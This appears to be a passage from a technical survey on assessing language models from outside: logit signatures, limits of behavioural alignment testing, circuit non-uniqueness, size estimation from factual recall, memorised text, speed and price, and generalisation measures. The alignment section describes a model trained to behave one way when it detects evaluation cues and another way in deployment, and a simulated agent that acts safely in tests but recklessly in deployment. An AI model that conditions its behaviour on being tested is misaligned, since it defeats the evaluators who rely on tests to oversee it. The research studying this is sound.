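Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step, which puts it on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) later showed, in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, that anyone who knows a model's ellipse can tell its outputs from those of other models, even a slightly earlier version of the same model. For a model 4,096 wide, finding the ellipse from outputs alone takes about 8.4 million score vectors, while finding the width takes only slightly more than 4,096. The ellipse is identifiable in principle, but the researchers roughly estimated that fitting it for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years of computation, so this is little help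 to an outsider.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) builds a similar matrix from longer continuations instead of single tokens. Its singular values decline gradually, roughly as a power of their position in the list, with no sharp drop to mark where to stop counting. The apparent number of directions therefore depends on how much error the assessor will tolerate.

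The main obstacle now is access to token probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the 2024 work. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered these probabilities in the form the methods need, and only for a few models.

### Whether good behaviour identifies alignment

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good behaviour in tests cannot identify alignment, because an aligned model and a conditionally misaligned one may produce the same test results. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*. Testers often treat good test behaviour as evidence that a model is also aligned outside the tests.

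The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of conversations, that the space of possible models includes two that behave identically in all of those conversations and differently elsewhere, and that models can respond to cues that they are being evaluated. The proof is that if two models give the same probability to every response in every tested conversation, they also give the same probability to every set of test results, so no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish them.

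Any real test uses a finite number of trials, but that alone does not invalidate it. The 3/*n* bound still holds after *n* clean trials drawn at random from real use, regardless of what the model would do in unsampled conversations. However, a finite sample cannot rule out a fault that appears only after one secret phrase.

The theorem depends mainly on its assumption that the space of models is rich enough to contain a pair that the tests cannot separate. Its conclusion, that the tests cannot separate that pair, is valid but leaves open whether such pairs occur in practice. To show that one can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. When the announcement was reworded, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880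 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wording rather than to evaluation in general, so an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed odd behavior.

The proof would work without cues, since two models that differ only on untested inputs are enough. But cues make the result much more worrying because they let a model pass every test and still misbehave in a large share of real use. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails mark the bridge in every test layout, but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always steers away from the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In deployment, their failure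 rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

Cues can only do this much damage if they are informative, and the paper bounds how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common, and the best guess about whether a conversation is a test, using everything the model sees, is right only 55% of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. That bound is far too loose for the certificate in the previous section, which allowed security holes in 1 answer in 1,000. For clean tests to support a claim that strict, the evaluator would have to make them so realistic that the best guess was right at most 50.05% of the time.

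### Two ways to break the tie

One reply to Santos-Grueiro is that training does not produce all possible models equally often. It may favour simple solutions, and a model that behaves well everywhere seems simpler than one that first checks whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to create the switching model. This shows that training can produce such a model, but those examples directly rewarded switching. The experiment did not test training that doesn't reward switching, which is the case the objection is about.

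Knowledge about training would help by narrowing the possibilities, just as it helped in the quiz to know that the model guessed blindly. If it ruled out switching models altogether, good behaviour in tests would count for much more. If it only made them unlikely, passing the tests would not make them less likely still. Suppose a switching model and an aligned one would both pass the same tests. An assessor who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the model is the switching one will still have those odds after a million clean trials.

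The other reply is to look inside the model, which adds a different kind of reading. Santos-Grueiro recommends this too, without claiming that current tools are good enough. In an example where it works, he and colleagues compared a network of four noisy units containing feedback loops with a simple chain that has the same outputs for every input when the experimenter reads them. Trials that record only inputs and outputs give no evidence about which network is present. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

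Partial access, like no access, can leave a property undetermined. A study by He and colleagues sought to measure *integrated information*, which one theory of consciousness uses to express how far a system works as a whole. When one of four units went unrecorded, networks with very different amounts of integrated information could produce identical recordings. Any valid 95% interval would then have an average width of at least 84% of the largest possible value, however long the experiment ran. In a related case with two unrecorded units, setting one of them to a chosen value distinguished networks that no amount of passive recording could tell apart.

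For alignment, the assessor would also need to know which internal difference to look for. Both well-behaved and misaligned models may register that they are being tested, so finding this would not show whether a model is aligned. The assessor would need to know what the model does with that information.

### Whether internal explanations are unique

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then working out what each piece of it calculates. But several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B.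 Researchers can't choose between them by preferring the smallest circuit, because the two are the same size.

Intervening on single units helps distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails the same test when A is set to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both units matches the full network every time.

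Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simple logical operations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Even with interventions, this search found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

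As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Larger networks are impossible to search completely, so Méloux and colleagues examined just the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers.

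Yavuz (2026) found similar ambiguity in language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using questions that need two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the first step alone often made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. For 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

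The kind of intervention can also change the conclusion. Yavuz found 12 neurons that supplied a nearly constant signal that a model needed for every question about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. That result alone would suggest that the 12 neurons held the answer, but the preference hardly changed when Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals.

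Large models have so many candidate circuits that, in theory, some with little overlap will produce nearly the same output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such circuits exist under certain conditions. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures carried out identical functions in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. If that is typical, a claim about the function could be sound even if the choice of circuit was arbitrary. But the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so two assessors who filed different ones as evidence could be making different claims.

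The circuit a method finds can also change substantially when researchers replace their example prompts with equivalent ones. In response, *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees. A stable circuit is easier for others to check, but it may still be one of many.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not be necessary if an explanation only has to predict or control what a model does. A certificate can also make a weaker claim, such as "some set of at most *k* components carries this information", which can be true of several sets at once. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights by intervening on the running models. Each certificate puts an upper limit on how many components are needed, without establishing which circuit is the real one.

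## Calibrating on known models: estimating size from factual knowledge

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the undisclosed sizes of models from how many obscure facts they could recall, using models of published size for calibration. Outsiders can still question models this way, although they can no longer read the width of most commercial models from their output scores, and width alone would not give the total number of weights. The paper's first version, from spring 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion weights. Two other researchers corrected some of its scoring and questions and got about 1.5 trillion. The revised version, from July, gives 4.7 trillion. OpenAI has not published the true number.

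### Why facts take up room

A model can work out that 17 × 24 is 408 without having seen the answer, but it has to memorize that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810. If the year could be any of about 500, specifying it takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The model has to store those bits in its weights. If each weight can hold at most *c* bits, a model that has stored *F* bits of facts needs at least *F*/*c* weights.

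The usual figure for *c* is 2 to 4 bits per weight. The lower end comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (a different Li), who found that models could store about 2 bits per weight. They trained models on biographies of invented people, drawing each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, puts the information at 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could store about 42 million such biographies.

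The upper end comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the set-up, and a similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight.

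Li's size estimates use none of these numbers, and a bound calculated from them would be too low to be useful. About 1,300 questions at 9 bits each come to some 12,000 bits, so a perfect score would prove only that a model had at least several thousand weights. Estimating size from the score requires treating the questions as a sample of everything the model has stored and assuming that models fill their capacity to a similar degree. The storage limit explains why the score should depend on size, but the law linking the two comes from calibration.

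### The questions and the fit

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each tier, and used six "landmark" models of increasing ability to set the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a weaker landmark answered them correctly and a stronger one did not.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Weights | Example |
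|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Elgar) |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
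| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) |
| 7 | none | – | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. The harder tiers draw on Wikidata, a public database, and on the publication records of computer scientists. An answer about a scientist must give the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author, because a guess at the field alone would often be right. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. The overall accuracy *A* is the average of the seven tier scores.

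Common facts appear many times in web text and obscure ones only a few times, so a larger model remembers facts further down the scale. Within one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. The average of seven such curves, spaced along the scale, is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size:

*A* = α × log₁₀(*N*) + β

Here *N* is the number of weights in billions. Li's revised version fits this line to 93 open models from 19 developers and gets α = 0.159 and β = 0.242. Turning the equation round gives the estimate:

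*N* = 10^((*A* − β)/α)

Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, scores 46.5%. The exponent is (0.465 − 0.242)/0.159 = 1.40, and the estimate is 25 billion weights, close to the true 27 billion. Gemma 2 27B is the same size but scores 42.8%, so its estimate is 15 billion. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, for an exponent of 3.67 and an estimate of 4.7 trillion.

### How the inversion magnifies errors

Dividing by α turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in estimated size. One percentage point of accuracy changes the exponent by 0.01/0.159 = 0.063, which changes the estimate by a factor of 10^0.063, or about 1.16. Five points change it by a factor of 2.1, and ten points by a factor of 4.3.

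Li's 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. A factor of 3.2 corresponds to 8 points of accuracy in either direction, and little of that comes from the limited number of questions. With the 1,311 questions that remain in the revised version, chance in which facts are asked about typically shifts a score like GPT-5.5's by about one point, while models typically lie about five points from the fitted line. Even with unlimited questions, the factor would shrink only to about 3.1.

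To test the line, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the size of the missing one. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. This is a fair test of interpolation between known models, but it is easier than estimating the size of a new developer's model, because relatives of the missing model usually stay in the fit.

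The line's R² is 0.910, meaning that it accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. R² can be this high despite the threefold interval because the calibration models run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and over a range of nearly 12,000 to 1, even a rough fit accounts for most of the variation. Most observers believe the leading commercial models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Among the 41 open models of this kind, which cover a narrower range, R² is 0.67.

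Li predicts accuracy from size and inverts the result. The regression could also be run the other way, predicting the logarithm of size directly from accuracy. This would multiply the slope by R², which is below 1, and so pull every estimate towards the average calibration model. For a model that scores 30 points above that average, the direct method gives an estimate about a third lower. The direct method would be better if GPT-5.5 were a random draw from the same population as the open models, but commercial flagships don't come from that population.

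### Two corrections to the first version

The first version of the paper used 89 calibration models and subtracted a point for each wrong answer, while refusals scored zero. The fit had an R² of 0.917 and an interval factor of 3.0, so the estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 had a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the released code and found two problems.

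One was an undocumented floor on tier scores. According to the paper, these scores could go below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. If a small model gets 2% of tier 6 right and 90% wrong, and declines the rest, its tier score should be −88%. The floor makes it 0, which adds 12.6 points to the model's overall average. Small models guess more than large ones, so the floor raised their scores most and flattened the line. This made α smaller, so the inversion converts the same lead in accuracy into many more weights.

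Sturgeon and Chan also found problems with the questions. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those on computer scientists, who often shared a name with other researchers. One answer key gave Keokradong as the highest peak in Bangladesh, although later surveys favour Saka Haphong. Most of the doubtful questions were in the hard tiers, which matter most for the largest models.

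With both corrections, accuracy rose by 28 points for each tenfold increase in model size, compared with 14.7 before. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion weights, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the known models less well, with an R² of 0.815. For Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, the original estimate was 3.1 trillion and the corrected one was 0.68 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan took the size of the drop for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method's estimates depend too heavily on choices such as whether to apply these corrections. They did not present 1.5 trillion as the right answer.

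### Li's reply and the revised paper

Li accepted the criticism, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. Li also posted estimates for every combination of three choices: the penalty for a wrong answer, the floor, and whether to calibrate on all 89 open models or only the 37 mixture-of-experts models. Sizes are in trillions of weights.

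| Penalty | Floor | R², all models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | R², experts only | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.777 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.826 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.792 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.802 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

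The fourth row uses the first version's method. It gives 8.8 trillion instead of 9.7 trillion because the paper reported each model's higher-scoring mode, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when it could reason before answering.

Depending on the scoring rule, the table puts GPT-5.5 at anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion weights, and at either the same size as Claude Opus 4.7 or five times as large. Li had picked the rule that best fitted the open models, which seems reasonable, but the best rule depends on which open models are included. Among the rules in the table, the one that best fits all the open models gives an estimate of 8.3 trillion weights for GPT-5.5, while the one that best fits the mixture-of-experts models gives 4.2 trillion. Li concluded that the paper should have reported a range instead of a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed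 models.

The revised version drops the penalty. No tier score can then be negative, so the floor has no effect and there are two fewer settings to adjust. Li also removed 89 questions and added calibration models. These changes presumably explain why the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 7.6 trillion parameters in the reply to 4.7 trillion in the revision, since both figures were calculated without the penalty.

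Li defends the choice as simple, arguing that readers should prefer an estimator that nobody can tune towards a desired answer. That protects against one kind of abuse, but it does not make the estimate of 4.7 trillion more likely to be true. On the revised questions, a quarter-point penalty with a floor fits the known models slightly better (R² of 0.936) and gives 4.1 trillion. Without a floor, penalties from a quarter of a point to two points give estimates from 3.0 trillion down to 1.0 trillion. The published interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion accounts for the scatter of models around one fitted line, but not for the choice of penalty and floor, which changes the line.

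### Refusals and thinking

Without a penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. A model that declines to answer when unsure therefore appears to know less than one that guesses, even if both have stored the same facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% in Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. On the revised line, these scores correspond to 1.1 trillion weights for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. This 22-fold drop in estimated size is probably due mostly to refusals.

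The same tendency to decline questions makes recent Claude Opus models look small. The revised paper estimates Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion parameters, about a quarter of its estimate for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Subtracting two points per wrong answer raises the Opus 4.7 estimate to 1.5 trillion and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. No single penalty is neutral between models trained to refuse and models that aren't. Li now describes the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds, and notes that nobody has shown how many of the questions they refused they could have answered correctly.

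Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, provides a cleaner check because the weights usually stay the same. When they do, any difference between the estimates with and without thinking is an error of the method. In the first version, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across 27 pairs, enough to inflate the estimate by a factor of 1.4. Grok 4.20 had one of the largest gaps, with estimates of 110 billion weights without thinking and 540 billion with it. Sturgeon and Chan's corrections reduced that gap only from a factor of 4.9 to 3.9, but reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 from 2.2 to 1.2. Thinking seems to help a model retrieve facts it already has, since the gains were largest in the middle tiers and vanished in tier 7.

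### Beyond the largest known model

The largest calibration model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, and the only others near that size are versions of Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion. On the revised line, a model with 1.6 trillion weights should score 75%. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so its size estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond 1.6 trillion weights, where there are no known models to check it.

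The line cannot stay straight indefinitely, because it would reach 100% accuracy at about 58 trillion weights. It may start to bend early, because strong models have almost nothing left to gain on the easy tiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scores between 95% and 100% on each of the first four. To keep the average rising by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, the last three tiers would have to gain about 37 points each. In the first version, the open models gained about 10 points per tenfold increase on tier 5 and practically none on tiers 6 and 7. If the line flattens, the largest models are bigger than their estimates. Training on more obscure text would have the opposite effect, because a smaller model could then get a high score.

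The few anchors at the top are also unusual. Kimi K2.5 was the landmark for tier 5, so that tier consists of questions it answered correctly, and its score is too high by construction. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking is about ten times too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the landmark for tier 6, has the same problem as Kimi and is the furthest of all from the known models. A good fit to the known models does little to constrain estimates that far out. With a floor, increasing the penalty from a quarter of a point to two points lowers R² from 0.936 to 0.920 but raises the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9.4 to 34.5 trillion parameters.

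Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion weights, which allows a rough check. Li's first version came close to this figure, with estimates of 2.1 and 3.2 trillion. But its intervals were so wide that they could easily include Musk's figure. The corrected range for GPT-5, a comparable model, runs from 0.23 to 7.6 trillion and would also have included 3 trillion.

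### What survived the checks

Accuracy on obscure facts still rises with the logarithm of model size under every scoring rule that Li or the critics tried, and Sturgeon and Chan think the idea of estimating a model's size from its factual knowledge is sound.

The most thoroughly tested result is that the relation between size and factual accuracy does not change with time. On reasoning tests, newer models do far better than older ones of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. If newer models fit the same facts into fewer parameters at the rate researchers have proposed for general ability, accuracy in Li's revised data should have risen by 1.29 points a month. It rose by 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Sturgeon and Chan had tested the first version's result by allowing for differences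 between developers and between model families, dropping the landmarks, and scoring with and without the floor. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every test. An assessor can therefore use a calibration from last year's models on this year's, which would not be true of a reasoning test.

The total number of weights in a mixture-of-experts model also predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 in the revised version. Sturgeon and Chan point out that these figures exaggerate the difference, because most of these models use between 10 and 40 billion weights per token, which leaves little variation to fit. In the first version, the typical error in estimating a left-out model was only about 13% larger with weights used per token than with total weights.

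### A lower bound from famous texts

An assessor who needs only a minimum size can make a safer claim. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, which are so widely copied that practically every developer's training data includes them. Each prompt gives the model 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 texts, and larger models predict the next word correctly more often.

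Nikolić combines each model's 444 accuracy figures into a single index and fits a curve to 19 open models that use all their weights for every token. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, its estimated size was within a factor of 2 of its true size, so Nikolić uses half the estimate as a lower bound. To get a second bound, Nikolić compares the target with each known model text by text. If the target scores higher on average by more than chance would explain, Nikolić treats it as the larger model. This test counts each text as one observation, however many fragments it supplies, because a model that is unusually accurate on *Hamlet* will do better on all its fragments. Nikolić publishes the higher of the two bounds.

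The lower bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true size. By the formula for clean trials given earlier, 16 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%. The bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, held only because the estimate was halved from 302 billion to 151 billion. The unhalved estimate was too high even though Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model cannot recall more than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

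For closed models, the method gives at least 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus bound rules out neither the 5.3 trillion in Li's first version nor the 1.4 trillion after Sturgeon and Chan's corrections. The Sonnet bound conflicts with the revised factual line, which gives Sonnet 4 only 49 billion weights, with an upper limit of about 157 billion, less than half of Nikolić's bound. One possible reason is that a cautious model has less reason to refuse to complete a famous sentence than to answer a question about an obscure researcher. The two methods disagree in the same way about Anthropic's small models. Li's first version had Claude Haiku 4.5 at less than half the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's estimate for the newer model is about twice as large.

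Training a model not to recite books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would lower the bound without making it false. Extra training on the same books could make the bound too high. The comparison test also cannot return more than 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest ordinary open model available, which may be why Sonnet 4 and the newer Sonnet 4.6 receive the same bound.

### Estimates from speed and price

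Before these tests, outsiders mostly estimated a model's size from *inference economics*, the cost of running it. To produce each token, chips have to read the weights in use from memory, so a larger model is slower or more expensive to serve. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* applied this to GPT-4o, which OpenAI was serving at more than 100 tokens per second at a low price. It compared that speed and price with those of scaled-down versions of GPT-4 and estimated about 200 billion weights, but warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. Li's first version estimated 720 billion, with an interval from 241 billion to 2.1 trillion, so the two ranges overlap only between 241 and 400 billion.

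Estimating size from a model's speed has different confounds from estimating it from knowledge. Refusals don't affect speed, but the type of chip, the number of requests served together and the precision of the stored weights do. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the delay before a model's first token with an estimate of its width. In tests on 32 open models, this method recovered the number of weights to within 53% for models with more than 3 billion weights.

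Price alone is much weaker evidence. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, fitted a power law to the listed prices of models with known sizes and got an R² of 0.46. Prices rise more slowly than size, so estimating size from price magnifies differences in price. Doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by four on their 2026 curve and by about eight on their 2025 curve. The 2026 curve puts Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens, at 46 trillion weights, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion, while the 2025 curve puts a $5 model at about 1,800 trillion.

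GPT-5.2 Pro cost $21, twelve times as much as the standard GPT-5.2, and its estimated size is 144,560 trillion weights. Premoli and colleagues include the figure as a warning, since no model of known size cost nearly as much, and suggest that the price partly reflects premium positioning. Developers also set prices by different rules. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for requests over 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

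## Calibrating when true values are unknown: estimating complexity from the loss

Li could check the size estimates against 93 models of published size, but an assessor estimating the complexity of a model's learned solution has no known values to check against. Complexity matters because two models can fit their training data equally well for different reasons. Suppose two networks learn to add hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, and both get all 100 training sums right. One has stored the 100 answers, which takes about 358 bits, while the other has found the rule. Their training losses are equal, but only the second will reliably get the remaining 44 sums right.

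The assessor can test a clock on the other 44 sums, but outsiders rarely know which questions are new to a large language model, and the inputs that matter most may be too rare to find. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate complexity from how the loss changes when they perturb the weights. A network that has stored a table presumably needs more of its weights set precisely than one that has learned a short rule. All the measures below require the model file, so an assessor who can only query the model cannot use them.

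### Flatness and the size of the weights

Training leaves a model near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights make its predictions worse or leave them unchanged. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly in every direction. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima are simpler, because their weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to write down, and that a network with a short description is less likely to have memorised its data. Other researchers measured complexity by the size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares.

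In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that anyone can change the flatness of a common type of network without changing its behaviour. A network with two weights shows how. It multiplies its input by *w*₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by *w*₂. It has learned to return 1 when the input is 1, and its loss is the squared error, (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)².

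| | *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 | *w*₁ = 10, *w*₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive input *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Output for a negative input | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to *w*₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 4 | 200 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, because the second multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1. But the second minimum is 50 times as sharp, and its weights are much larger. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of such a network has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature.

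Measuring flatness by volume instead of curvature doesn't help. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness by the size of the connected region in which the loss stays within ε of the minimum. In the example, this region is the strip between the curves *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 − √ε and *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 + √ε. The strip gets thinner as it runs outwards, but its area is still infinite, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition.

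These counterexamples are constructed, and ordinary training may seldom produce such lopsided weights. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) makes this argument, accepting the counterexamples but pointing to a strong correlation in practice between sharp minima and errors on new data. Experiments are needed to test whether flatness works on the networks people actually train.

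### Tests on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test. They trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks, systematically varying the training settings, and compared more than 40 measures with how well each network *generalised*, that is, performed on new data. Some measures failed unexpectedly, while others looked promising. Measures based on sharpness predicted generalisation best, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*.

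However, a measure that predicts well on average can still fail badly in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same set separately in many environments, each a particular experimental setting, instead of averaging over them all. Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction, so changes it indicated would help actually hurt. Some measures held up in 90% of environments on one set of images, SVHN, but none was robust across both sets tested. This is a serious problem for an assessor, because the model under test comes from a single environment, and nobody may know whether the measure fails there.

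Later work has mostly been discouraging. One reply to Jiang and colleagues was titled *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), and *Position* (2025) argues that many of the measures are fragile. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied small two-layer networks. In some settings, they proved that flat minima generalise. In others, some of the flattest networks did not generalise, and training methods that seek flat minima failed too. In a third group of settings, those methods succeeded even though some equally flat networks generalised badly, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

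The amount of training data also matters. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared minima on the loss calculated from a small dataset. Minima found by training on a large dataset tend to look sharp on that loss, yet they generalise better than any of the flat minima the experiments found. An assessor who used flatness to choose between models trained on different amounts of data could therefore pick the worse one.

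### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory*, which describes models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour, as in the two-weight example. Its measure of complexity is the *learning coefficient*, written λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted this measure to a single trained network. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents it as a measure of a network's effective complexity around a minimum.

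Let *w*\* be the trained weights, and let K(*w*) be the amount by which the loss at *w* exceeds the loss at *w*\*. Within a small ball around *w*\*, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings for which K is less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ *c* × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(*m* − 1)

The constant *c* depends on details such as curvature. The whole number *m*, called the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the last factor disappears. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It measures how fast the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, whereas flatness concerns how large that set is.

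If the model has one weight and K = *w*², then K is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so *c* = 2, λ = 1/2 and *m* = 1. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the interval by a factor of 10.

| Excess loss K | V(ε) | λ | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| *w*⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
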